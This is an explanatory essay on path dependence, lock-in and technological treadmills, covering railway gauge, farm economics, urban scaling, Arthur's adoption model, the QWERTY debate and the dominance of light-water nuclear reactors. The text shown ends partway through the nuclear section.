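# Path dependence and technological treadmills: nuclear power, fossil fuels and the development of advanced AI

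## What path dependence, lock-in and treadmills are

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, not only on present costs and preferences. Economists and historians use the idea to explain why societies keep some technologies long after the original reasons for choosing them have gone. Lock-in occurs when leaving a technology or arrangement has become so costly that it persists even if another would serve better. A treadmill is a situation in which people must keep working or innovating just to hold their position or avoid harm. These ideas all bear on how far a society can change its mind about a technology once it relies on it.

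Railway track is an example of path dependence. More than half of the world's routes use rails 4 feet 8½ inches (1.435 metres) apart, although most engineers have favoured a wider spacing. Puffert, an economic historian, traces the figure to George Stephenson, the English railway pioneer, who knew it from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle and kept using it. If Stephenson had learned his trade at a different group of mines, trains in Chicago might well run on track of a different width today.

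Lock-in explains why the gauge stayed the same. Wheels have to fit the track, and a railway almost never replaces all its track and rolling stock at once, so each new carriage has to use the old gauge. Neighbouring railways also gain by matching, because trains can then cross from one to the other.

Path dependence and lock-in can occur separately. If two equally good cafés stand side by side, passers-by may join whichever already has people in it, so which one is busier that evening depends on who came first. This is path dependence without lock-in, because customers can easily switch the next day. A city's sewers show lock-in without path dependence, since abandoning them would be ruinous but the city would probably have built them whatever the order of events. Lock-in is not always harmful. A shared railway gauge is very useful even if a wider one would have been better.

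### Design, use and consequences

Lock-in can apply to a technology's design, its use or its consequences. Lock-in of design means it is hard to switch to a different version of the technology. Lock-in of use means it is hard to stop using the technology at all, and lock-in of consequences means it is hard to undo what the technology leaves behind.

Petrol shows that a design, people's reliance on it and its consequences can differ in how hard they are to reverse. For much of the twentieth century, refiners added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking. Governments eventually banned the additive, refiners found substitutes, and most drivers carried on as before, so the design turned out to be changeable. Giving up cars would have been much harder in any suburb where the shops are five miles from the houses. Lead from old exhaust fumes still lies in the soil beside busy roads, and neither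 a new fuel nor lighter traffic will remove it. Whether motoring is "locked in" therefore depends on which of these people mean. Money and coordination can usually change a design, but they may not be enough to reverse a consequence, because chemistry or physics limits how fast that can happen.

### Why technologies become hard to leave

A technology has increasing returns to adoption when each new user or unit makes it more attractive to the next adopter. One source is learning, because manufacturers get better at making a product as they make more of it. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, a device that costs £100 after the first thousand units costs £80 after two thousand and £64 after four thousand. Economies of scale depend instead on current output. A bakery that spreads the price of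 one large oven over more loaves has a lower cost per loaf, but it loses that advantage if sales shrink.

A technology can also become more useful as more people adopt it, as the telephone did. Economists call this a network effect. Complementary equipment has a similar effect, because someone with four batteries for one brand of cordless drill has a reason to buy that brand's saw. The economist W. Brian Arthur built a model in which effects like these turn a small early lead into a lasting one.

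Other forces make a technology harder to leave without improving it. *Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency* (Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the idea across eight fields, from economics to agrarian studies, and found sources of lock-in besides machinery. Laws and official procedures are written for the existing arrangement, and staff build their skills and expectations around it. Consumers form habits. Markets and credit develop around the existing equipment. One can add organised interests to this list, since the firms, workers and towns that live off a technology know what they would lose, while the people who would gain from its successor may not yet know it. Gregory Unruh's term "carbon lock-in" describes how such forces reinforce one another in the case of fossil fuels.

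A sunk cost is money that someone has already spent and cannot recover. On its own, it should not affect what they decide next. A person who has paid £40 for a concert and wakes up with a fever has lost the £40 whether or not they go, so they should consider only whether the evening would be better spent at the concert or in bed.

Past spending shapes later choices, and it can do so without anyone making a mistake. Suppose an old power station costs £30 per megawatt-hour to run, including fuel, wages and repairs, and its builders needed another £35 per megawatt-hour to recover the cost of construction. A new kind of station costs £45 per megawatt-hour, including construction. An investor who owns neither compares £45 with £65 and picks the new kind. The old station's construction money has already been spent, so its owner compares £45 with £30 and keeps it running.

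Puffert regards this as the most trivial form of path dependence, since it lasts only as long as the equipment does. By contrast, Stephenson's gauge outlived every rail and wheel of its day because the parts had to fit one another. But a power station may operate for several decades. People also make the mistake of spending more on a failing project to avoid admitting a loss.

### The farmer's treadmill

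Security updates for a computer on the internet are a small example of a treadmill. Each update protects against the new ways attackers have found to break in, but does not leave the machine safer than it was a year earlier. The term's use in economics goes back to Willard Cochrane, an American agricultural economist who applied it to farming in 1958.

Cochrane started from the fact that a single farmer sells too little to affect the market price. A seed or machine that raises yields or lowers costs will therefore raise that farmer's return, so there is always an incentive to adopt it, as CAPI's *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005) explains. Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, part of an international assessment of agricultural science, describes what happens next. The first adopters sell more at the old price and make a windfall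 profit. Others copy them, total output rises and the price starts to fall. It can fall a long way, because people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper. Farmers who have not adopted now earn less for the same work, so they must adopt too. Those who are too poor, old or ill to do so eventually drop out, and the remaining farmers take over their land. The process repeats when another technique arrives.

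Economists disagree about whether farmers as a group end up worse off. Debertin (2001), in *Are American Farmers Better Off as a Result of Technology Gains?*, cited the economist Luther Tweeten's finding that by 1999 American farm productivity was 3.94 times its level of 1910–14, while the ratio of the prices farmers received to the prices they paid had fallen to 36 per cent of its earlier value. Multiplied together, those figures imply about 40 per cent more revenue for each dollar of inputs. Debertin repeated the calculation for 1949 to 1994 with slightly different data. Productivity rose to 2.58 times its starting level and the price ratio fell to about 33 per cent of its starting value, which implies roughly 16 per cent less revenue for each dollar of inputs. The answer seems to depend on the period and the data series. National averages also cannot show whether Cochrane's claim about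 early and late adopters is right.

Dewbre, Lenaerts and colleagues report a more hopeful result in *Understanding the Impact of Agricultural Productivity on Farm Income*. They simulated a 10 per cent productivity gain for Mexican maize and beans a thousand times under different plausible assumptions, and farm income rose on average for both crops. The responsiveness of trade to price was among the assumptions that mattered most, which fits Cochrane's logic quite well, since the price falls less where trade can absorb extra output. The result comes from a simulation, though, and even if farmers gain on average, a farmer whose rivals adopt a cheaper technique still has to follow them.

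### The accelerating treadmill of cities

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, used the word for something larger. They compared cities of different sizes in the United States, China and Europe and fitted the formula Y = Y₀ × N^β. N is a city's population, Y is some total such as wages or road surface, Y₀ is a constant and the exponent β (beta) measures how fast the total rises with population. An exponent of 1 means the total grows in proportion to population. The exponents clustered around 1.2 for measures of wealth and innovation and around 0.8 for measures of infrastructure. The last column below shows what each exponent implies per person.

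| Quantity | Exponent β | Amount per person in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, US, 2001 | 1.27 | 21% more |
| Serious crimes, US, 2003 | 1.16 | 12% more |
| Total wages, US, 2002 | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Total housing, US, 1990 | 1.00 | the same |
| Road surface, Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | 11% less |
| Petrol stations, US, 2001 | 0.77 | 15% less |

They then asked how a city would grow if it spent its resources partly on maintaining the people it has and partly on adding new ones. If maintaining one person costs R per unit of time and adding one costs E, population grows according to

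dN/dt = (Y₀/E) × N^β − (R/E) × N

Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate per person, (Y₀/E) × N^(β − 1) − R/E. The value of β determines how this rate changes with population. When β is exactly 1, the rate is constant and the city grows exponentially, like compound interest at a fixed percentage. When β is below 1, the rate declines as the city grows, until growth stops at a maximum size. When β is above 1 and the city is large enough to cover its maintenance, the rate rises with population. Growth is then faster than exponential, and in the equation, population becomes infinite after a finite time.

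No real city reaches that point, because resources run out first. In the model, the city then stagnates and collapses unless a major innovation changes the conditions for growth and starts a new cycle. Each cycle starts with a larger population, N, and the time before the next major innovation is needed shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(1 − β). If β is 1.2, a city ten times as large has about 37 per cent less time. Bettencourt and colleagues put the interval at a few decades for a large city, and suggested that the same "accelerating treadmill" probably applies to companies.

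This prediction comes from a model. The 2007 paper's historical evidence for it includes New York, where periods of accelerating growth came at shorter and shorter intervals, but one city's history cannot establish a general law.

Critics have also questioned the exponents. *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Shalizi, 2011) re-examined economic output in 366 American metropolitan areas. Population accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in total output (on a logarithmic scale) but only 24 per cent of the variation in output per person. Most of the fit for total output came from bigger cities having more people. Other curves fitted about as well, including one in which output per person rises with the logarithm of population and one in which it levels off. Predicted long-run growth depends on which curve is used. Growth still accelerates under the logarithmic curve but never becomes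 infinite in a finite time, while under the levelling curve it settles into exponential growth.

In reply, Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013) pointed out in *The hypothesis of urban scaling* that a logarithm closely matches a power law with an exponent near 1 over the range of recorded city sizes, so a good fit for the logarithm does not rule out the power law. That is fair, but a good fit for the power law does not rule out the logarithm either, and the prediction of a finite deadline needs the power law to hold.

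A more damaging objection is that the growth equation takes an exponent found by comparing cities at a single date and treats it as the rule by which each city grows. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) shows that the two can differ. For total wages in 363 American metropolitan areas, comparing cities gave an exponent of 1.13 in 2006, but the average exponent for individual cities followed through time was between 4 and 5. For built-up area, comparing cities gave an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7, but the area of each city grew roughly in proportion to its population.

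Costs may also catch up with benefits. Sarkar (2026), in *Superlinear cities, finite limits*, shows mathematically that if burdens such as rent and commuting have a higher exponent than income does, the net benefit per person peaks at a finite city size, even with both exponents above 1. Across 102 Australian urban areas, average rents and commuting distances did rise faster with population than average earnings. (Sarkar, too, compares cities at one date.)

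Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, extend the equation to a whole civilisation, which they conjecture would eventually need innovations faster than people could produce them. Every doubt about the equation also applies to their conjecture. Cochrane's treadmill is less doubtful, because it requires only competing sellers and a price that falls as output rises.

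### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that people generally cannot foresee a technology's harms when it is easiest to control. By the time the harms are known, the technology is hard to control. For example, a town can easily redraw a street plan before building starts, but nobody knows then where the traffic will jam. When the jams appear, houses already line the streets. Collingridge attributed the inflexibility of mature technologies to entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that harms are hard to foresee because early technologies are still changing and many of their effects become visible only when people deploy them widely.

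The dilemma describes a tendency, and exceptions are easy to find. Engineers knew from the start that nuclear reactors would produce radioactive waste. Governments took the lead out of petrol decades after it had become standard, at a cost that societies accepted. Calling a technology "entrenched" is therefore not very informative. An analysis of nuclear power, fossil fuels or advanced AI needs to identify which difficulty is present (changing the design, giving up the use, undoing the consequences or keeping up with a treadmill) and how strong it is.

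## How a market can settle on one technology, and the dispute over the keyboard

A design can become hard to change even when nobody planned it and every buyer chose sensibly. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) describes an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody minds which side they use, but once one side gets well ahead, everyone gains by joining it. The winning side need not be the better one, and a dog running into the road on the first morning might decide which side wins. After that, offering individual drivers a small reward to switch sides would probably achieve nothing.

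### A race between two technologies

Arthur's model replaces the two sides of the road with two technologies, A and B, that compete to succeed an older one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A and half (type S) prefer B, but they arrive in random order. Both types also get more from a technology that more people have already adopted. In simplified form, the payoffs are:

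| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | u + r × m | r × n |
| Type S | r × m | v + r × n |

Here m people have already adopted A and n have adopted B. u is the strength of type R's preference for A, v is the strength of type S's preference for B, and r is the gain from each past adoption.

A's lead is d = m − n. Someone of type R chooses A as long as d is above −u/r, and someone of type S chooses B as long as d is below v/r. Between those limits everyone follows their own taste, so the lead rises by one whenever a type R arrives and falls by one whenever a type S arrives. It follows a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. The limits are called absorbing barriers because beyond either one, both types choose whichever technology is ahead, so its lead grows with every adoption and the other never catches up.

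Suppose type R prefers A by 4.5, type S prefers B by 3.5, and each past adoption of a technology adds 1 to its value. Type S switches to A once A leads by more than 3.5, which means 4 because leads are whole numbers. Type R switches to B once B leads by 5. The barriers are therefore at +4 and −5.

Let P(x) be the chance that A wins when its lead is x. The next adopter is equally likely to raise or lower the lead, so

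P(x) = ½ × P(x + 1) + ½ × P(x − 1)

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, so P(x) must rise in equal steps from 0 at the lower barrier to 1 at the upper one:

P(x) = (x − lower barrier) / (upper barrier − lower barrier) = (x + 5) / 9

From an even start A wins with probability 5/9, and with a head start of 3 it wins with probability 8/9. Similar reasoning gives the average number of adoptions before lock-in, (4 − x) × (x + 5), which is 20 from an even start and only 8 with the head start. (An online guide, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, misprints the formula for P(x) and gives B's chance instead.)

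An observer who knew every payoff could therefore predict that one technology would take the market, and roughly how soon, but not which one. Arthur used "small events" for whatever the observer does not notice, which in this model is the order in which people arrive. That order matters less when more adopters prefer one technology than the other. If 60 per cent of adopters are of type R, A's chance of taking the market from an even start rises from 56 to 89 per cent.

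A subsidy has much more effect at the start than after the market has locked in. At the start, a payment of 1 to everyone who adopts B moves the barriers to +5 and −4 and cuts A's chance of winning the market from 5/9 to 4/9. After the market has locked in to A, the same payment soon has no effect, because each further adoption of A adds 1 to the payment needed to attract adopters to B.

| A's lead | Payment that brings type S back to B | Payment that brings type R to B as well |
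|---|---|---|
| 4 | more than 0.5 | more than 8.5 |
| 10 | more than 6.5 | more than 14.5 |
| 50 | more than 46.5 | more than 54.5 |
| 100 | more than 96.5 | more than 104.5 |

Winning back type S would make the outcome uncertain again, but A would still be more likely to win. To make B's victory certain, a government would have to win over both types and keep paying until B led by 5. If A led by 100, that would take 105 adoptions of B in a row. Arthur concluded that a government that clearly prefers one technology should steer adoption towards it from the start. He also doubted that subsidies could keep two such technologies in balance, since a small subsidy would not help the losing technology and a large one would drive out the winner.

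None of this happens without increasing returns. If past adoptions make no difference, type R always chooses A and type S always chooses B. One technology will usually be somewhat ahead, but its lead grows much more slowly than the market. After 10,000 adoptions a typical lead is about 100, which gives the leader 50.5 per cent of the market. If each adoption instead lowers the payoff by 1, both types choose the other technology once one gets too far ahead. A's lead in the example then stays between −4 and +5, and the market again splits evenly. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns of this kind, because the best dam sites are used first. Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market for similar reasons, although Robin Cowan later argued that one *design* of nuclear reactor had locked out the others. Two technologies can also coexist if the gains from adoption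 run out before either is far enough ahead to lock out the other.

### The case for QWERTY as an accident

Arthur gave the standard typewriter keyboard as an example, and David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the example famous. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent six years improving a typewriter whose metal typebars struck the paper from below, out of the typist's sight. If two bars jammed, the machine kept printing the same letter until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and the gunmaker Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873.

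At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival manufacturers soon found ways to eliminate the jams, and some offered an "Ideal" keyboard with a row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began offering QWERTY too.

David attributes QWERTY's success to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which its inventors had adapted to Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could already use, and typists wanted to learn the layout they would find in most offices. Each choice of QWERTY made the next more likely, as in Arthur's model. It also became cheaper for manufacturers to change the keys on their machines, while typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.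 Expectations may also have helped, because people had good reason to learn whichever layout they thought would win.

August Dvorak and William Dealey patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David cited a wartime US Navy experiment in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. He concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system", though he added that one story could not show how much of the economy works this way.

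### The attack on the evidence

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. The Navy experiment was weak evidence for Dvorak's layout, since Dvorak was the Navy's chief expert on time-and-motion studies and the work took place under his auspices. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page about the layout, describes the experiments as biased at best and possibly fabricated. In the mid-1950s Earle Strong ran a properly controlled study for the US government, and its results ended serious efforts to switch. Liebowitz and Margolis also cited ergonomic research that put the Dvorak layout's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Donald Norman, a specialist in the design of everyday objects, puts it at about 10 per cent.

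The size of the advantage matters because retraining takes time. Someone who loses 20 working days to retraining and ends up 5 per cent faster needs another 400 working days to make up the lost work. At 30 per cent faster, within the range Apple advertised in the 1980s, they would need 67 days. A beginner has nothing to unlearn, but may still prefer the standard layout because other people's computers use it.

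As Puffert points out, Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of how QWERTY first became the standard. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but gave no evidence that any did so when touch typing was new. They also inferred that QWERTY must have been good, since manufacturers competed hard on features and still adopted it. That is plausible, but a manufacturer would also have adopted a mediocre layout if most trained typists already knew it.

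Later research gives more reason to doubt that QWERTY was a poor design from the start. The typebars of early Remingtons hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars tended to jam when struck in quick succession. With 26 letters and only 44 bars, some letters had to be neighbours. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, counted how often letters on neighbouring bars occur together in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. On an 1896 Remington with the QWERTY layout, a typist would have typed such a pair about once every 860 words, compared with once every 27 words with Dvorak's layout and once every 14 with an alphabetical one.

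In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) describe QWERTY as part of a deliberate and efficient business strategy. They examined about 600 letters and other documents connected with Sholes and his partner James Densmore, although few of them discuss the keyboard. In November 1872 Densmore typed a letter on the new layout and complained that "I had to unlearn as well as learn", but by the end of the letter he was getting used to it. Historians still debate the layout's origin, as Language Log's *QWERTY forever* notes, and some connect it with the telegraph.

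This is strong evidence against calling QWERTY an inferior accident in the 1870s, but it does not explain why people still use it on computers, which have no typebars. Galbraith and Kay suggest some reasons that do not involve path dependence. Kay's results for Spanish are harder to explain without it. French, German and Italian typewriters had modified layouts that suited the letter pairs in those languages. Spanish typewriters kept QWERTY, although four letter pairs that cause trouble on a QWERTY machine occurred 1,330 times in a Spanish novel, and the corresponding pairs for the Italian layout occurred once. Kay provisionally suggests that Spanish-speaking countries were too small a market to justify a special layout and that American exporters dominated the trade.

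### Three degrees of path dependence

The argument about keyboards was part of a more general one about whether markets can settle on the wrong technology. In Arthur's example with two types of adopter, neither outcome is wrong for everyone. His 1989 article added a case in which all adopters have the same tastes. A is worth 10 to the first adopter, and its value rises by 0.1 with each adoption. B is worth only 4 at first, but its value rises by 0.3 with each adoption. The first person chooses A, which makes A even better for the second, and nobody ever tries B. Yet a hundred people who all chose B would get a total of 1,885, against 1,495 from A. To reach that total, the first 20 would each have to accept less from B than the 10 they could get from A.

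Liebowitz and Margolis replied in 1995 that real markets have ways around this. If a firm owned B and could foresee its potential, it could sell B at a loss to the early customers and recover the money from later ones. As Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts, they thought David's view of competition was "sterile" because it left out entrepreneurs, guarantees, rental markets and advertising. They divided path dependence into three degrees:

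| Degree | What it means | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| First | History decided the outcome, but no alternative would have been better | Driving on the left or the right |
| Second | An alternative would have been better, but people could not have known this in time, or changing would cost more than it is worth | The standard railway gauge |
| Third | A better alternative was available and worth the cost of adopting, but people failed to adopt it | Disputed |

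Only the third degree would show that a market had failed, and Liebowitz and Margolis said that nobody had demonstrated a case of it. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, called the classification of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy. Puffert replied that supporters of path dependence were mostly interested in other cases, usually ones where people could not foresee how a technology would develop. The outcome can matter a great deal even if nobody could have corrected it. It also determines which firms profit, which the three degrees leave out.

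Part of the disagreement comes from judging the technology at different times. Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of switching, so an arrangement that people keep because leaving is expensive may be efficient by their test. That is the right test for someone deciding whether to switch today, but it cannot show that the original choice was good, because the cost of switching is a result of that choice.

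British coal wagons may be the best candidate for the third degree. Until the middle of the twentieth century, the railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons, many of them owned by collieries. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and given society a return of about 24 per cent. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and regulations required it either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines. But Scott did not work out whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the rules earlier, so the case does not quite meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard.

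It is much easier to show that a technology has persisted than that a better one lost. Wherever railways have replaced several gauges with one, they have kept one of the earliest. Spain still has its own gauge because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion, even though the gauge has become more of a nuisance as trade with the rest of Europe has grown. Claims that the losing technology was better have a poorer record. Liebowitz and Margolis presented substantial evidence that Sony's Betamax video system was not superior to VHS for ordinary consumers, although many people believed it had a better picture. Early Betamax cassettes could not hold a whole American football game.

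It is hard to do better than this with historical evidence, because the losing technology never received as much investment as the winner. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have beaten petrol cars if engineers had developed them as fully, and cited a 1970 NASA study concluding that a steam car could match the fuel costs of the time. But an estimate on paper is weak evidence compared with decades of work on the petrol engine.

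### Running the choice again

The ideal test would be to restart history several times and compare the results. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* (2022), a review of research on innovation, judges that small-scale attempts to do this show at least a noticeable amount of path dependence. In one of the best-known attempts, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 unfamiliar pop songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers placed the others at random in one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world, so the worlds amounted to eight runs of the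 same history.

The eight worlds produced different hits. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who could not see others' choices. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second version of the experiment, the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The successful songs' lead then grew, and it became harder to predict which songs would succeed.

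In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) later misled some of their 12,207 participants by inverting the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not last across the market as a whole.

These experiments show that copying can make an outcome depend on its early history. They are weaker evidence about lock-in, because a song does not improve when more people download it and listeners lose nothing by choosing an unpopular one. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, came closer to Arthur's question by having people in a laboratory choose between competing platforms, sometimes after giving the inferior one a head start. In a passage quoted in Klein's (2009) *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, they write that a laboratory has the advantage that everyone can be clear which platform is inferior.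 The better platform won every time. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, likewise found that the market tipped to the more efficient platform when the two differed mainly in quality.

The result depends on the experiment's design, however. Bozzo (2009) objected that Hossain and Morgan's payoffs did not reproduce learning by using, in which a technology improves as people adopt it, and that other payoffs could easily have produced lock-in. Economists who later repeated the experiment with Hossain's program files found that people ended up worse off when the inferior platform began with a monopoly. A head start can evidently do lasting harm in some conditions, but these experiments cannot show how often those conditions occur outside a laboratory.

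Clancy thinks path dependence in technology is probably strong but has limits. A different history would have changed the timing, order and details of inventions, but the major kinds of technology would probably have appeared eventually. His companion review, *How common is independent discovery?*, finds that researchers quite often reach the same idea separately when they know it will be important, and less often otherwise, which fits this view. On this account, nineteenth-century inventors would almost certainly have produced some kind of typewriter without Sholes, but they might well have arranged its keys differently.

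## Why most reactors use light water

Reactors are a more consequential case than keyboards. At the end of 2024, 351 of the world's 417 operating power reactors used light water (ordinary water) to cool the core and slow the neutrons. They made up 90 per cent of nuclear capacity (International Atomic Energy Agency, *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World*, 2025). Engineers in the 1950s had many other designs to choose from. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan (1990) argued that light water came to dominate largely because the US Navy had developed it first, and that it may well be inferior to designs it beat.

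### Coolant, moderator and the three main rivals

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. When a neutron hits an atom of uranium-235, the atom may split, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons that can split further atoms. A coolant carries the heat out of the core to make steam for a turbine. A moderator slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons are much more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235.

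Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a reactor running on it can sustain a chain reaction only if few neutrons are lost. Ordinary water slows neutrons very well but absorbs some of them. A light water reactor therefore needs uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent uranium-235. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each contain an extra neutron, absorbs far fewer neutrons, and so does pure graphite. Reactors that use either can run on natural uranium, although heavy water is expensive to produce and graphite cores have to be large.

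| Type | Coolant | Moderator | Fuel | Early champions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium | United States |
| Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Heavy water | Usually natural uranium | Canada |
| Gas-graphite | Carbon dioxide | Graphite | Natural uranium, then enriched in later British reactors | Britain, France |

Light water reactors come in two kinds. In a pressurised water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling, and this water heats a second circuit, where steam forms. In a boiling water reactor, steam forms in the core and goes straight to the turbine.

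### How light water got ahead

Cowan reports that in 1955 engineers could list about 100 types of reactor that were not obviously impractical. By 1958 they were seriously considering about 12. Power companies had hardly any experience of running reactors by then, and much of the reduction came from military needs.

Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, wanted a compact and reliable power source for submarines. He tried pressurised water in the *Nautilus* and liquid sodium in the *Seawolf*. The *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955 and performed well. The *Seawolf*'s sodium system leaked, and the Navy later replaced it with a pressurised water reactor. According to an article on path dependence in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the sodium design had superior characteristics but was less reliable. Sodium also reacts violently with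 water, a particular drawback at sea. These were sensible reasons to choose pressurised water for submarines, but they had little to do with producing cheap electricity on land.

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the American government became anxious to show that it led the world in peaceful nuclear power too. In Cowan's account, this hurry favoured the design that was furthest along, which was Rickover's. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency in charge, chose his team to build the first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. The station's pressurised water reactor came from an abandoned plan for an aircraft carrier and began producing electricity in December 1957.

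Federal support for nuclear power was very large. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) puts the AEC's research at about 20 per cent of all federal research and development spending just after the war, falling to about 10 per cent by the early 1960s. Around 40 per cent of the AEC's research money went to power reactors. Congress also limited the industry's liability for accidents. The study estimates that this protection was worth at least as much, up to 2005, as the AEC's research budget for civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972, though it describes such estimates as highly uncertain. The protection applied regardless of reactor type, but light water gained most from it because American utilities bought almost nothing else.

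Gas-graphite reactors led at first in Europe. They too had military origins, since operators could refuel them while they ran, which suited the production of plutonium for weapons. They also freed Britain and France from depending on American enrichment plants. In 1958 the United States signed an agreement with Euratom, the atomic energy community of six western European countries. It offered loans, guaranteed fuel and shared research to European companies that built American types of reactor. The United States also sold enriched uranium at a subsidised price, which removed much of the advantage of reactors that didn't need it. The agreement produced only three power stations, but they gave companies in Italy, West Germany, France and Belgium direct experience with light-water reactors.

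American manufacturers then made light water look cheap. Between 1962 and 1965, General Electric and Westinghouse offered utilities complete plants at a fixed price and took on the risk of overruns. They lost heavily on these contracts, but other utilities concluded that nuclear power could compete with coal and ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967. The manufacturers' strategy was close to what Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a promising technology to do. It worked for the design with the richest sponsors, which was not necessarily the best design.

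France gave up gas-graphite reactors in 1969, soon after President de Gaulle, who had supported the French design, left office. The state electricity company preferred light-water reactors, which had far more orders and operating experience abroad. All 57 of France's operating power reactors are now pressurised light-water reactors. Britain built a second generation of gas-cooled reactors and turned to light water only in the late 1970s. By then, a country that kept its own working alternative would have had to pay for improving it almost alone, while buyers of light-water reactors could draw on other countries' experience.

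### Why the lead lasted

Cowan's first explanation is learning, one of the increasing returns in Arthur's model. He cites evidence of a learning rate of about 10 per cent in the capital cost of plants built by the same firm. At that rate, a firm's sixteenth plant costs 34 per cent less than its first. Suppose the first plant of a familiar design cost 100 and a rival design would be 20 per cent cheaper at equal experience. The rival's first plant would cost 80, but the familiar design's sixteenth costs only 66, so a utility would still choose the familiar one. (The 10 per cent isolates the effect of experience. Total costs in the United States rose over the same period for other reasons.)

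His second explanation is that utilities don't know how well an untried reactor design will perform. They can find out only by building and running one, and few want to be the first to do so.

A made-up example shows why this can be a problem even when every utility is sensible. A familiar design produces electricity at £50 per megawatt-hour. A new design has one chance in four of costing £40 and three in four of costing £60, which averages £55. A utility that needs one plant will choose the familiar design. But if the country is going to build 20 plants of the same size, using the new design for the first adds an average of £5 per megawatt-hour to that plant's cost and has one chance in four of saving £10 per megawatt-hour at each of the other 19. The average saving across those 19 plants adds up to £47.50 for each megawatt-hour the first plant produces, more than nine times the average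 cost of the trial. The utility that runs the trial takes all the risk, but other utilities receive most of the benefit.

Several governments paid for such trials. But early trials can be few (the *Seawolf* was a single submarine), and a good design may still lose if its first plants go badly for accidental reasons, because each failure makes the next trial harder to justify.

### Did a better design lose?

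Cowan cited load factors as evidence that light water was not superior. A plant's load factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. In his figures, which run to 1987, light water reactors averaged 63 per cent and heavy water reactors 73 per cent, partly because most heavy water reactors can change fuel while running, whereas light water reactors have to shut down. A heavy water plant of the same size could therefore spread its construction cost over 16 per cent more electricity. Cowan also cited Canadian cost comparisons that favoured heavy water, though these need some caution because Canada designed and sold heavy water reactors.

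The comparison of load factors has since reversed, as the IAEA figures for 2022 to 2024 show. The last column gives the share of expected output lost to breakdowns and other forced outages.

| Type | Load factor | Lost to planned shutdowns | Forced losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water | 91.4% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Pressurised water | 81.0% | 12.3% | 3.3% |
| Heavy water | 74.1% | 21.5% | 3.1% |
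| Gas-graphite (all British) | 71.3% | 16.8% | 8.7% |

Heavy water reactors now lag mainly because of planned shutdowns. Canada has been shutting down large reactors for years at a time to rebuild their cores, and the IAEA still counts a reactor as operational during this work. Heavy water reactors of less than 600 megawatts, many of them in India, averaged 81.5 per cent, while larger ones averaged 69.7 per cent.

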